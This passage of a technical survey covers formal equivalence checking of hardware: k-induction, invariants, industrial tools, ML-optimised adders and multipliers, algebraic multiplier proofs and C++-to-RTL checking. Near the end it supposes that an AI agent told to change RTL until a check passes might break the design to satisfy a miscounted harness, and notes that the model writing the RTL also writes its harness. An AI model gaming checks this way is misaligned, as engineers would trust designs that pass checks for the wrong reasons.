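| 1 | 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 |

After the third state, it returns to the first. The outputs agree in all three reachable states, so the counters are equivalent. Early sequential checkers also explored the reachable states of larger machines, using BDDs to represent whole sets of states at once, but the BDDs often grew too large.

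K-induction avoids calculating the reachable states. Let I(s) mean that s is a starting state, T(s, s') that the machine can go from s to s' in one tick under some input, and P(s) that the outputs agree in s for every input. The checker picks a number k and tries to prove two formulas:

```
base:   I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂,sₖ₋₁)   ⇒   P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)

step:   P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ)   ⇒   P(sₖ)
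```

The base case of k-induction proves that the two designs agree for the first k cycles after reset, which is the same kind of bounded proof that bounded model checking produces. The induction step proves that k consecutive cycles of agreement, starting from any state, are always followed by another. Together they prove that the designs agree in every cycle after reset.

With k = 1, the base case holds for the counters but the inductive step fails. The solver returns a joint state in which the binary counter holds 00 and the one-hot counter holds 010. Both outputs are 0, so P holds. On the next tick, the binary counter moves to 01 and outputs 0, while the one-hot counter moves to 100 and outputs 1. This is a false counterexample because the starting state has one counter at 0 and the other at 1, which can't happen after a reset.

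A larger k removes more of these states. Of the 32 joint states, 16 have equal outputs. Of those 16, 8 still have equal outputs after one more tick, 4 through two more ticks, and 3 through three more. Those 3 are the reachable states, so the step succeeds at k = 4.

The other remedy is to keep k at 1 and add the missing fact. In *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, Seufert and Scholl (2026) set out the three conditions that such a fact, called an inductive invariant, has to meet:

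```
I(s) ⇒ INV(s)                   it holds at the start
INV(s) ⇒ P(s)                   it guarantees equal outputs
INV(s) ∧ T(s,s') ⇒ INV(s')      no tick can break it
```

For the counters, a suitable invariant is that h2 = q1, h1 = q0 and exactly one of the three h registers is 1. It excludes the false counterexample, where h1 is 1 but q0 is 0. Every tick also preserves it, because the one-hot counter only rotates its single 1 and the binary counter changes to match.

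Increasing k doesn't always make the proof succeed. Seufert and Scholl give a small retimed circuit with two unreachable states that lead to each other. The outputs agree in both, so the machine can alternate between them for any number of steps and then move to a state where the outputs differ. The induction step therefore fails for every k. The standard fix is to require all the states in the step to be different. Because there are finitely many states, the method then eventually succeeds on equivalent designs, although the k it needs may be impractically large.

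### Finding the invariant automatically

Writing invariants by hand is slow, so most sequential checkers guess them. *Sequential Equivalence Checking without State Space Traversal* (van Eijk, 1998) introduced this method by extending sweeping to circuits with memory. The checker first groups signals from both designs that are equal in the starting state. It then assumes that the signals in each group are equal now and checks whether they will still be equal after one clock cycle. If a group fails, the checker splits it and repeats the check with the weaker assumption. The process must stop because the checker can split groups only a limited number of times. If corresponding outputs still share a group at the end, the designs are equivalent.

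Equalities between the counters' existing signals are too weak to prove the counters equivalent, because they allow the binary counter to hold 11, a state it never reaches and from which the two machines diverge. Van Eijk solved this by adding signals. When registers feed all the inputs of a gate, the checker adds a copy of the gate fed by the values those registers will load next, so the copy computes the gate's output one tick later. For the gate that computes (not q1) and (not q0), the copy computes q1 and (not q0). This equals q1 in every reachable state but not in state 11. With that equality added, the checker can finish the proof without help.

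The method never accepts designs that differ, but it can fail to prove that equivalent designs are equivalent. Van Eijk tested it on standard benchmark circuits after retiming and heavy optimisation. On average it still found a counterpart for 54% of the signals in the reference, and it proved equivalence for all but two of the circuits, which were too large for the BDDs it used.

IBM developed the same idea into an industrial tool, SixthSense. It provisionally merges signals that may be equal, then tries to prove each merge correct, choosing from about a dozen methods. Baumgartner and colleagues report using it on a redesigned arithmetic unit with 82,151 registers in the old version and 82,165 in the new. SixthSense could not pair 17,062 of the registers but still proved the designs equivalent in 85 minutes. A 64-bit multiplier with about 2,000 registers in each version took six hours.

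A check can end in a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result that gives only the number of cycles free of mismatches. Baumgartner and colleagues say that inconclusive results are uncommon and that experts could nearly always resolve them by retuning the tool. At Intel, by contrast, Kaiss and colleagues found that most designs were too big to check whole and had to be cut into pieces. KiranKumar and colleagues describe other ways to reduce the work, such as proving unchanged blocks separately and then leaving them out, or splitting the inputs into cases.

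The two companies also disagreed about the starting state. Intel's Seqver assumes that the register values at power-up are unpredictable, so it searches for a sequence of inputs that brings both designs from unknown values to a definite state. If it can't find one, it stops. IBM's engineers supplied the state after reset. They argued that they nearly always knew it, that some redesigns need different reset sequences from the originals, and that methods without a given starting state rarely handled more than a few thousand registers. IBM's proof therefore does not show that the hardware actually starts in the supplied state, and IBM treated that as a separate verification task.

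### Guarantees and costs compared

According to Seufert and Scholl, checking a proposed retiming invariant is coNP-complete, like combinational equivalence checking, whereas sequential equivalence checking in general is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder. It remains PSPACE-complete even when the two designs differ only by an unknown series of retiming and resynthesis steps, each of which preserves the design's behavior.

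| | Combinational, with matched registers | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| A pass guarantees | Equal outputs for ever, if matched registers start equal | Equal outputs for ever from the stated starting states |
| Worst-case difficulty | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Large example | 1.28 million cells in 3.9 hours (Golson) | About 240,000 registers, both designs together, in 40 minutes (Baumgartner and colleagues) |
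| Changes it can't handle | Most retiming, re-encoding and new pipeline stages | None in principle, but changed latency needs extra instructions |
| Typical failures | Unmatched registers, false mismatches, time-outs on dissimilar logic | Inconclusive results, wrong starting state or constraints |

The large examples come from different machines, years and designs, and both had many internal matches, so they show what was possible rather than what is typical.

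Combinational checking is easier than sequential checking and remains the standard method. Rahim, Rampon and colleagues (2004) write in *An Efficient Flip-Flops Matching Engine* that commercial tools apply combinational methods to designs with memory mainly because exploring states takes so much computation. 李 (2025) still classes comparing RTL with netlists as combinational in *大语言模型时代下硬件形式化验证的机遇和挑战*, a set of slides on language models and formal hardware verification.

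### Four decades in industry

IBM began using automatic equivalence checking in production in 1982, according to Darringer, Davidson and colleagues (2000) in *EDA in IBM*. Its Static Analysis System compared gates with the higher-level design for mainframes such as the 3081 and ES/9000, so engineers no longer had to simulate the gates to test their function. In 1994, a successor, Verity, extended the check to circuits that engineers had drawn transistor by transistor. Verity combined BDDs with other methods and chose among them according to how much the two designs differed in structure.

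Commercial tools spread in the 1990s as more companies adopted automatic synthesis. Philipson's survey lists four equivalence checkers in 2001, from Avant!, Mentor, Synopsys and Verplex, and describes equivalence checking as a mature technology that the big suppliers had taken over. Start-ups had moved on to property checking.

Sequential checking arrived later. By 2006 IBM had run SixthSense on many thousands of comparisons, and Intel was using Seqver widely on its processor designs. IBM used a sequential check to compare each revision of the RTL with the one before, then a combinational check to compare the final RTL with the netlist. This approach would also suit an AI agent, which could change the registers freely in RTL as long as the synthesis program did not change them afterwards.

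Comparing each revision with the last can also save a great deal of computing. KiranKumar and colleagues' older method proved Intel's arithmetic operations from scratch. It needed ten machines and took three to five days, depending on which machines were available. Comparing the new version with one already proved took less than an hour on a single machine.

### Guarding against errors in the checker

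An equivalence checker is a large program, and a bug in it could pass a faulty chip. The first protection is to keep it independent of the software it checks. If a synthesis program and a checker shared the code that interprets Verilog, both could misinterpret a line in the same way, and the checker would miss the error. Engineers used to suspect that Synopsys's checker, Formality, lacked this independence because Synopsys also sells the leading synthesis program. Golson dismissed the idea in 2002, saying that the two programs shared some code, such as the file readers, but that different people had developed the critical parts.

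A company can also run a second checker from another supplier. Golson ran the same netlists through two checkers, but to compare their speed, not to look for bugs. A second checker helps most with errors of interpretation, because independent developers are less likely to make the same ones.

Proof certificates protect against errors in the solver's reasoning. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by simulating it, but a verdict of "equivalent" is harder to confirm, so many SAT solvers log the steps that led to it. In the common DRAT format, the log lists the clauses that the solver added, ending with an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A much simpler program checks every addition. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers built specially for miters that log whole sweeps this way, including the merging of internal signals. Such a proof establishes equivalence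 only for the formula that the solver received, so if the equivalence checker mistranslated the Verilog, the conclusion may be wrong even though the certificate is valid.

Certificates are rarer for sequential checks. ABC's sequential checker repeatedly rewrites and retimes the designs before proving anything, and Seufert and Scholl consider it difficult, perhaps infeasible, to produce a certificate for that whole process. They knew of no other specialised equivalence checker that produces certificates, so they built one. Their checker outputs an inductive invariant, and a separate program checks that it meets the three conditions above. If the checker retimed the designs first, it converts the invariant back to apply to the originals.

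The tool proved equivalence for all 21 benchmark circuits that had undergone only retiming. When the logic was also optimised, it failed on three, and ABC also failed on one of those. Checking the certificates took less than ten seconds in all but three cases, and at most seven and a half minutes.

The tool accepts suggested invariants from any source, including the program that changed the design. An AI system that re-encodes a controller could therefore supply the invariant with its new RTL, much as Omohundro proposed. A wrong suggestion would slow the check, but it couldn't make a faulty design pass.

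## Arithmetic circuits and logic networks optimised by machine learning

Adders, multipliers and most other logic blocks must each compute an exact function, but engineers can build them in an enormous number of ways. They suit machine learning because a program can search for a smaller or faster circuit while the function stays fixed. The original circuit, or an arithmetic formula, then serves as the specification. Adders are easy to check against it, but even a good equivalence checker can fail to verify a multiplier.

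### PrefixRL and the choice of adder

The slow part of addition is the carry. In the simplest adder it moves up one position at a time, as in addition by hand, so the top bit of a 64-bit sum has to wait for all the positions below it. A prefix adder shortens the wait by working out in advance what blocks of neighbouring positions will do with a carry. It starts with two bits for each position:

```
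g = a AND b      this position generates a carry
p = a XOR b      this position passes on a carry from below
```

It then combines an upper block H with the block L just below it:

```
g(HL) = g(H) OR (p(H) AND g(L))
p(HL) = p(H) AND p(L)
```

The combined block generates a carry if its upper part does, or if its lower part does and the upper part passes it on. As with ordinary sums, the grouping doesn't affect the result, so the designer can choose which blocks to compute. For four positions, extending the block one position at a time takes three combining cells and three steps, while processing the two halves in parallel takes four cells but only two steps. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 blocks that the designer can include or leave out, far too many to try every combination.

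*PrefixRL* (2022) describes a reinforcement-learning agent from Nvidia that makes this choice. The state is a grid showing which blocks the adder computes, and an action adds or removes one block. After each action, conventional software turns the blocks into gates and optimises them. The reward is the improvement in area and delay. Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that this optimisation took about 35 seconds per 64-bit adder and that training took over 32,000 GPU hours.

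After every action the agent takes, a legalisation step repairs the grid, for example by adding a block that another one depends on. The grid therefore always represents a correct adder, however bad the agent's choices are. A bug in the software that generates or optimises the gates could still break the adder, so the finished netlist needs an equivalence check, which NVIDIA's account doesn't mention.

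NVIDIA reports that its best 64-bit adder had 25% less area than one from a leading commercial tool at the same delay. It also reports that Hopper, its 2022 GPU architecture, contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. Instances are copies, so there may have been far fewer distinct designs. NVIDIA doesn't give the saving for the whole chip.

### What Google disclosed about AlphaEvolve's circuits

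AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, edits Verilog directly. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators score the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced that the agent had "removed unnecessary bits" from a highly optimised arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and that Google had integrated the change into an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its own AI chip.

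A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that the agent had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of the next-generation TPUs. The announcement doesn't make clear whether this was the same circuit.

The 2025 announcement's only statement about verification is that a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" confirming that the circuit still works. Google has also said that TPU designers validated the change and that synthesis tools later in the design flow independently found the same saving. It has not published either version of the circuit, the size of the saving or the assumptions about inputs. It also has not said whether the methods included an equivalence proof or only simulation. The 2026 announcement gives no details of verification.

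The assumptions matter because some inputs may need a bit that others don't. Suppose a circuit multiplies two signed 8-bit numbers, each between −128 and 127. The largest product is −128 × −128 = 16,384. A signed 15-bit number can hold at most 16,383, so this product needs 16 bits, but every other product fits in 15. If the software never uses −128, as is the case with some neural network software, a designer can safely remove the sixteenth bit.

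With the bit removed, the circuit gives −16,384 for that one pair out of 65,536. A test of 10,000 random pairs would miss the error about 86% of the time. An equivalence checker would find it, and the engineer would then have to reject the change or add a constraint excluding −128. The constraint makes the proof succeed, but someone must still make sure that −128 never reaches the circuit. In Google's case, the RTL itself probably made the removed bits redundant, because a synthesis tool normally has access only to the RTL, not to the data that the chip will process, and could not otherwise have found the saving.

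### Generating circuits that are sure to be right

Researchers have also applied machine learning to small logic networks with no arithmetic structure. In *Circuit Transformer*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an 88-million-parameter model to write a smaller equivalent of a given circuit, one token at a time. Before each step, the program blocks any token that would make equivalence impossible, so the new circuit is always equivalent to the original, though it may be larger than necessary.

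The program can determine which tokens to block only if it has the correct output for every combination of input values. According to *Logic Synthesis with Generative Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a circuit with k inputs and l outputs requires 2^k × l constraints. A circuit with eight inputs and two outputs needs 512, but a 64-bit adder would need 2^128 for each output bit. The method can therefore handle only small circuits, or small pieces of large ones.

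The alternative is to let a model write freely and repair its mistakes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Graph Structured Programs for Circuit Generation with Large Language Models*, describe a system called CircuitEvo that keeps a population of correct circuits written as short programs. A language model combines or alters them, usually breaking something, and a conventional synthesis tool then adds logic to restore the function. If F is the intended function and G is what the model wrote, the repair has the form:

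```
F = (G OR A) AND B
```

A is 1 wherever G wrongly gives 0, and B is 0 wherever G wrongly gives 1. Suppose the model writes the faulty selector ab + a'c + b, which is wrong only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, where it gives 1 instead of 0. Then A can be 0 everywhere, and B is "a OR (NOT b) OR c", which is 0 for that input alone. The repaired circuit is correct but larger, so the system keeps only the smallest repaired circuits for the next round.

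Bai and colleagues report circuits 6.74% smaller on average than those of the best earlier methods. CircuitEvo also works from a full table of outputs, and its largest circuits had 16 inputs, so their tables had 65,536 rows.

Larger designs need a separate check. In *RTLScout*, Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent rewrite a 16-bit floating-point multiplier, then refined the results with conventional optimisers. The smallest final design had 34% less area than the starting one, and the fastest, a different design, had 38% less delay. Conventional gate-level optimisation alone, with the same computing budget as the final refinement stage, reduced area by 23% and delay by 35%, so the agent contributed much less than the full reductions, especially for delay.

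The multiplier has 32 input bits, so Arnold and colleagues could simulate every final design on all 4.3 billion input pairs, which is as conclusive as a proof for a circuit without memory. They also ran 14 benchmark designs through a similar system and verified the best versions with equivalence checkers, except for two 32-bit multipliers. For those, they relied on simulating a million inputs each, a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

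### Why multipliers are hard to compare

A multiplier starts like long multiplication, with a table of small products. Two 64-bit numbers give 4,096 of them, each the AND of one bit from each number. The rest of the circuit adds them up. An array multiplier adds the rows one after another, while a Wallace tree adds many of them in parallel. The two designs compute the same product, but most of their intermediate sums differ. SAT sweeping therefore finds few signals to merge, and binary decision diagrams (BDDs) run out of memory.

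SAT solvers have made little progress on checking whether two multipliers are equivalent. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, cites a test on multiplier comparisons from the 2025 SAT Competition in which Kissat, a leading modern solver, did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat. Liew also proves that, for associativity, the difficulty is not due to poor search.

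Standard SAT solvers in effect build proofs by resolution, a rule that takes "A or x" and "B or not x" and concludes "A or B". A solver can't finish faster than the shortest such proof allows. For the law (xy)z = x(yz), with n-bit numbers and any of the usual multiplier designs, Liew shows that every resolution proof has at least this many steps:

```
2^Ω((n / log n)^(1/4))
```

The bound eventually outgrows every polynomial in n, but Ω omits a constant factor in the exponent, so the bound gives no definite running time for 64 bits. It also doesn't directly cover the more common task of comparing two multipliers. For the simpler law xy = yx, Beame and Liew had earlier found resolution proofs whose length grows at most as n^6 log n. At 64 bits that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, ignoring the constant factor, but the solvers didn't find these proofs in experiments.

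### Multiplication checked by algebra

The law (xy)z = x(yz) has a short proof if the prover treats x, y and z as whole numbers instead of separate bits. Algebraic provers take the same approach to circuits. They replace each gate with an equation in ordinary arithmetic, where every signal is 0 or 1:

```
AND:   z = xy
NOT:   z = 1 − x
XOR:   z = x + y − 2xy
```

A multiplier for two 2-bit numbers, a1 a0 and b1 b0, shows how the method works. It forms four small products and adds them in columns:

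```
p0 = a0·b0     p1 = a1·b0     p2 = a0·b1     p3 = a1·b1

s0 = p0
s1 = p1 XOR p2      c  = p1 AND p2
s2 = p3 XOR c       s3 = p3 AND c
```

The circuit is correct if the number on its outputs always equals the product of the numbers on its inputs. In other words, the following polynomial must be zero for every input:

```
8·s3 + 4·s2 + 2·s1 + s0 − (2·a1 + a0)(2·b1 + b0)
```

The prover works backwards from the outputs, replacing each signal with the equation of its gate:

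```
s3 and s2:   8·p3·c + 4·(p3 + c − 2·p3·c)        =  4·p3 + 4·c
c and s1:    4·p1·p2 + 2·(p1 + p2 − 2·p1·p2)     =  2·p1 + 2·p2
so far:      4·p3 + 2·p1 + 2·p2 + p0 − (2·a1 + a0)(2·b1 + b0)
the p's:     4·a1·b1 + 2·a1·b0 + 2·a0·b1 + a0·b0
                 − (2·a1 + a0)(2·b1 + b0)        =  0
```

The remainder is zero, so the multiplier is correct for all 16 input pairs. If a designer had mistakenly used an OR gate for s1, its equation would be p1 + p2 − p1·p2, and the remainder would be 2·a0·a1·b0·b1. This equals 2 when all four bits are 1 and zero otherwise, so the faulty circuit gives 11 for 3 × 3 and the correct product for every other pair.

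Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026), in *Avoiding Big Integers*, explain that the remainder in this test is zero if and only if the circuit is correct, provided the prover replaces signals in order from outputs to inputs and simplifies x² to x, since x is 0 or 1. The method doesn't need a second multiplier with matching signals. An XOR gate and an AND gate with the same inputs form a half adder, whose outputs satisfy 2 × carry + sum = x + y. The xy terms cancel wherever the half adder is in the circuit, so the remainder can reduce to zero for both array multipliers and Wallace trees.

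### How large a multiplier the provers can handle

The polynomial can grow to millions of terms before it shrinks. Many of the extra terms are always zero, but the prover can't detect this at first. For instance, the sum and carry of a half adder are never both 1, so their product is zero, but the terms cancel only after the prover has expanded both. Provers therefore try to find the adders inside a netlist so they can remove these terms early. Logic optimisation makes the adders harder to find because it merges and shares gates across the boundaries between them.

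Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, measured the effect on 310 different 64-bit multipliers. They tested their own prover, Arisca, and three earlier ones before and after optimisation with two standard scripts, resyn3 and dc2. Each prover had up to 10,000 seconds per circuit. The table gives the number of multipliers proved.

| Prover | Original | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
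| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |

The benchmark contains no circuits from a learned optimiser, but such an optimiser could make the adders hard to identify in the same way. An engineer can sometimes avoid the problem by proving the multiplier correct before optimisation and then checking that each later version is equivalent to the one before.

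Arisca also handles the combinations of multiplication and addition that AI chips use. It took about 0.3 seconds to verify a unit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the results, and 15 milliseconds to verify a 256-bit adder. If the circuit that AlphaEvolve rewrote works on integers, a proof of this kind may well have been feasible.

Hofstadler and colleagues' prover, TalisMan2.0, solved all 207 of its benchmarks, including optimised multipliers of up to 128 bits, in under five minutes each. It avoids arithmetic on very large numbers, which slows other provers, by repeating the calculation with several small primes and keeping only the remainders after division by each prime. For a 64-bit multiplier, the absolute value of the specification polynomial is always less than 2^128, so it must be zero if it is divisible by eight different primes whose product is larger than 2^128.

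In a doctoral thesis, Kaufmann (2020) automatically verified 2048-bit multipliers, which suggests that width alone is not the main obstacle. The hard part was the last stage, where a fast adder produces the final product. Kaufmann's program replaced that adder with a simple one, used a SAT solver to prove the two equivalent, and checked the rest of the multiplier using algebra.

### Certificates and predictable running times

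The algebraic provers have also had bugs. Li and colleagues found that RevSCA-2.0 rejected some correct multipliers because its search for adders could change the circuit's logic. AMulet 2.2 sometimes replaced the final adder incorrectly. A false rejection only wastes an engineer's time, but a similar bug could in principle make a prover accept a faulty circuit.

Kaufmann's program could therefore write a proof certificate recording its algebraic steps. Because the program also used a SAT solver, a full proof needed certificates in two formats, and users had to trust the reasoning that joined them. *Adding Dual Variables to Algebraic Reasoning for Gate-Level Multiplier Verification* removes the need for the SAT solver by giving each signal and its negation separate variables in the algebra, so one certificate covers the whole proof. Among the newest provers, TalisMan2.0 does not yet produce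 certificates, which Hofstadler and colleagues list as future work, and Li and colleagues describe none for Arisca.

Engineers usually cannot tell in advance whether a prover will finish. Polynomial formal verification tries to settle this by proving that the time and memory needed to verify a whole family of circuits grow only polynomially with the number of bits. *PolyAdd* (2020) does this for three adder designs checked with BDDs. It also cites a similar result for one kind of Wallace-tree multiplier, verified with a different type of diagram.

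Müller and colleagues had language models write proofs of such bounds for adders, but left prefix adders and multipliers to future work. A chip team could accept only designs from families with a proven bound, which would guarantee that the check finishes in a predictable time. But this rule could exclude irregular circuits like PrefixRL's best adders, whose smaller area comes from a structure that no standard family has.

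## Checking hardware against a C++ or SystemC reference model

A floating-point unit or an encryption block can't be specified in a one-line formula, as an integer multiplier can, so chip architects often use a trusted program, called a reference model, to define what it should compute. They write it in C++ or in SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. An equivalence checker can then compare the RTL with the program instead of with another circuit. The main difficulty is that an ordinary C++ program has no clock, while the hardware spreads each computation over several cycles and may start the next operation before finishing the last.

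### Transaction equivalence

To check hardware against a C++ or SystemC model, checkers compare whole operations, or transactions. According to the trade site SemiWiki, equivalent inputs must always lead to equivalent outputs, ignoring timing. The engineer specifies when the hardware reads its inputs and when its result is ready.

Suppose the reference model multiplies two 16-bit numbers, adds a 32-bit number and keeps the lowest 32 bits:

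```c
uint32_t ref(uint16_t a, uint16_t b, uint32_t c) {
  return (uint32_t)a * b + c;
}
```

The RTL takes three clock ticks to do the same, but can accept new inputs at every tick:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  a1 <= a;        b1 <= b;   c1 <= c;   // first tick: store the inputs
  p2 <= a1 * b1;  c2 <= c1;             // second tick: multiply
  y  <= p2 + c2;                        // third tick: add
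end
```

The engineer maps the program's a, b and c to the RTL's inputs in cycle 0, and the program's result to y in cycle 3. The checker then unrolls the circuit, which means making a copy of the logic for each tick and feeding the register values from each copy into the next. With inputs A, B and C in cycle 0, it gets:

| Cycle | Values that belong to this operation |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B and C on the inputs |
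| 1 | a1 = A, b1 = B, c1 = C |
| 2 | p2 = A × B, c2 = C |
| 3 | y = A × B + C |

The checker also turns the program into a formula, unrolling any loops. A solver then searches for values of A, B and C that make y in cycle 3 differ from the program's result, and in this example there are none.

If the checker lets the registers hold any values in cycle 0 and the inputs take any values afterwards, the proof applies at all times, whatever the circuit did before. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (Kubavat, 2026) describes an open-source tool that works this way. In a design with control logic, arbitrary starting values can produce false counterexamples, as they do in k-induction. According to *Jasper C2RTL App for Datapath Verification* (Khera, 2022), Cadence's tool avoids them by starting from reset.

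If the engineer miscounts and maps the result to y in cycle 2, the check reads y while it still holds the previous operation's result. The solver might return A = 2, B = 3 and C = 4, with every register starting at zero. The program gives 10 and the circuit gives 0, even though the circuit is correct. This false failure looks just like a real bug, so an AI agent told to change the RTL until the check passes might remove a pipeline stage.

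### The tools and their limits

Clarke, Kroening and Yorav (2003), in *Behavioral Consistency of C and Verilog Programs Using Bounded Model Checking*, showed how to unroll a C program and a Verilog circuit into one formula. Their tool replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, then adds an assertion that the loop never needs another. If the assertion fails, the tool makes more copies. For a pointer, it builds an expression with a case for each object that the pointer might refer to, and asserts that the program never dereferences an invalid pointer. The method found a previously unknown bug in a small processor's instruction decoding in 97 seconds, but it ran out of memory on a small memory arbiter once the number of cycles was large enough.

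Three large suppliers sell tools for checking hardware against a C++ or SystemC reference model. *Verifying Complex Datapath Designs with HECTOR* (Koelbl, Vittal and Mahajan, 2021) dates the start of Synopsys' datapath work to 2002. Synopsys now sells HECTOR, short for "High-level Equivalence C++ to RTL", as part of a larger product. Cadence sells Jasper C2RTL. Siemens' *C++/SystemC/RTL Formal* describes SLEC System, which compares hand-written RTL with C++ or SystemC models that have different timing and interfaces.

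The program usually needs some preparation. SemiWiki advises HECTOR users to put an upper limit on every loop and to separate the computation from code for simulation and debugging. It also warns against reading a number byte by byte through a pointer, because the result depends on the order in which the machine stores the bytes.

Proofs are also harder because optimised RTL rarely computes the same intermediate values as the C++, which leaves few points where the two can be matched. In *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Designs*, Intel engineers explain that they look for looser relations instead. For example, they prove that the hardware's product equals the C++ product shifted by a certain number of places. Even so, the proof for one double-precision multiplication was inconclusive until they divided it into four steps that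 followed the multiplier's internal structure.

High-level synthesis makes the setup easier because the compiler that generates the RTL also determines how it corresponds to the C++. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensure Equivalence Of Synthesizable C++/SystemC Designs Against Generated/Handwritten RTL* describes a Siemens flow that builds this mapping automatically. The proof can still be hard, for example when loops are pipelined. In simple hardware, each pass through a loop takes a fixed number of cycles, so a checker can prove one pass at a time. *Automated Formal Equivalence Verification of Pipelined Nested Loops in Datapath Designs* (Behnam, Alizadeh and Taheri, 2017) explains that pipelined hardware starts each pass before finishing the previous one, so there may be no cycle in which its state matches the program's at the end of a pass. The paper's checker searches for matching values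 as it runs instead of comparing them at fixed points, and on average it was 112 times as fast as checks based on general-purpose solvers.

### Floating-point arithmetic

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, like a number in scientific notation. To add two of them, the hardware shifts one so that the exponents match, adds the fractions, shifts the sum back into standard form and rounds it. The IEEE 754 standard also defines zeros, infinities, subnormals (numbers too small for the standard form) and NaNs (undefined results such as 0/0). Engineers often split the proof into cases because the hardware uses different logic for each kind of number.

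In *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model*, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2016) used this method on part of an Arm graphics processor. They first proved that Arm's C model agreed with a built-in model of IEEE 754. They then compared the RTL with the C model and found that the RTL computed minimum and maximum incorrectly when both inputs were NaNs.

Comparing the RTL of an open-source 32-bit adder with C took 669 seconds as a single check. Splitting the comparison into five cases reduced the total to 195 seconds, including 169 for subnormals. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because the five cases may have left out mixed pairs, such as an infinity and an ordinary number. The infinity case covered the addition of two infinities, and the other cases may have followed the same pattern. A proof by cases is complete only if someone also shows that the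 cases cover every permitted input.

Multiplication is harder to verify. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) reports that automatic solvers stall on fused multiply-add, which multiplies and adds but rounds only once. The developers used solvers for the smaller operations and wrote structured proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, for the larger ones. They also arranged one comparison so that the same multiplication appeared on both sides and cancelled out. AI chips are easier to verify when they use short numbers. Koelbl and colleagues, who work for the company that sells HECTOR, say it can fully verify calculations at 16 bits or less without special preparation.

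### FormalRTL

Short floating-point formats are also the test cases for the most direct attempt so far to combine this kind of proof with a language model. Zheng and colleagues still consider the use of language models in equivalence checking relatively immature. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, describe a system that takes a C reference model and a written specification and produces RTL in three stages:

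1. A compiler analyses the C program and divides it into functions, along with the definitions each one needs. GPT-4.1 then writes a specification for each function.
2. GPT-5 writes a Verilog module for each function, starting with those that depend on no others. It also writes a harness, a short program that tells the checker how to compare the module with the C function.
3. The checker, hw-cbmc, is a descendant of Clarke and colleagues' tool. If it finds a counterexample, another program cuts the report down to the faulty function and the mismatched signals, and GPT-4.1 proposes a patch. GPT-5 takes over if the problem remains after five attempts.

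The 16-bit cases come from SoftFloat, a widely used C implementation of IEEE 754. The others are addition and multiplication in HiFloat8, an 8-bit format for Huawei's AI chips. Li and colleagues ran the system 20 times on each module and counted a run as a failure if 20 repairs did not fix it. Averaged over the 23 module versions, 49% of runs passed at the first attempt and 96% passed in the end. The results for some of the harder modules and complete operations were:

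| Module | Passed at first attempt | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, top level | 65% | 100% |
| 16-bit addition of magnitudes | 35% | 85% |
| 16-bit subtraction of magnitudes | 5% | 95% |
| 16-bit multiplication, top level | 15% | 95% |
| HiFloat8 addition | 70% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 addition over several cycles | 20% | 70% |
| HiFloat8 multiplication | 95% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 multiplication over several cycles | 60% | 80% |

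The rates for top-level modules are conditional on the modules below them already working. The 16-bit adder needs both magnitude modules, so the chance of building all of it in one pass was at most about 81% (85% of 95%).

On a HiFloat8 module that puts numbers into standard form, the full system succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 55% when it had no counterexamples to guide the repairs.

Li and colleagues tested the planning stage by comparing their system with a simpler one that received the C program as plain text and wrote and debugged each design whole. The simpler system used the same models and checker, with about the same total number of repairs. It did slightly better than the full system on a small rounding unit, where one repair could fix several functions at once. It never succeeded on the 16-bit adder, which needs over 1,100 lines of Verilog. The experiment doesn't separate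 the benefit of dividing the work from that of checking each part separately, because the simpler system did neither.

The proved designs were larger and slower than engineers' versions. The HiFloat8 multiplier was 37% larger and 85% slower, and the 16-bit multiplier was 21% larger and 42% slower. But a correct design can serve as the reference for later optimisation, and checking an optimised version against it needs only an RTL-to-RTL comparison.

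These operations also didn't strictly need a proof, because two HiFloat8 numbers have only 65,536 possible combinations. Arnold and colleagues simulated even their 16-bit multiplier on every input pair. 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic would be a harder test, because it has too many input combinations to simulate in full.

### When a language model writes the comparison

For the multiply-add circuit, a harness for hw-cbmc could look like this:

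```c
int main() {
  uint16_t a, b;  uint32_t c;           // no values set, so any are possible
  muladd.a = a;  muladd.b = b;  muladd.c = c;
  set_inputs();                         // apply the inputs in cycle 0
  next_timeframe();  next_timeframe();  next_timeframe();
  assert(muladd.y == ref(a, b, c));     // compare the results in cycle 3
}
```

According to the CPROVER Manual's *Hardware and Software Equivalence and Co-Verification*, next_timeframe() advances the circuit by one clock tick. The checker proves only what the harness specifies, and in FormalRTL the language model that writes the RTL also writes the harness.

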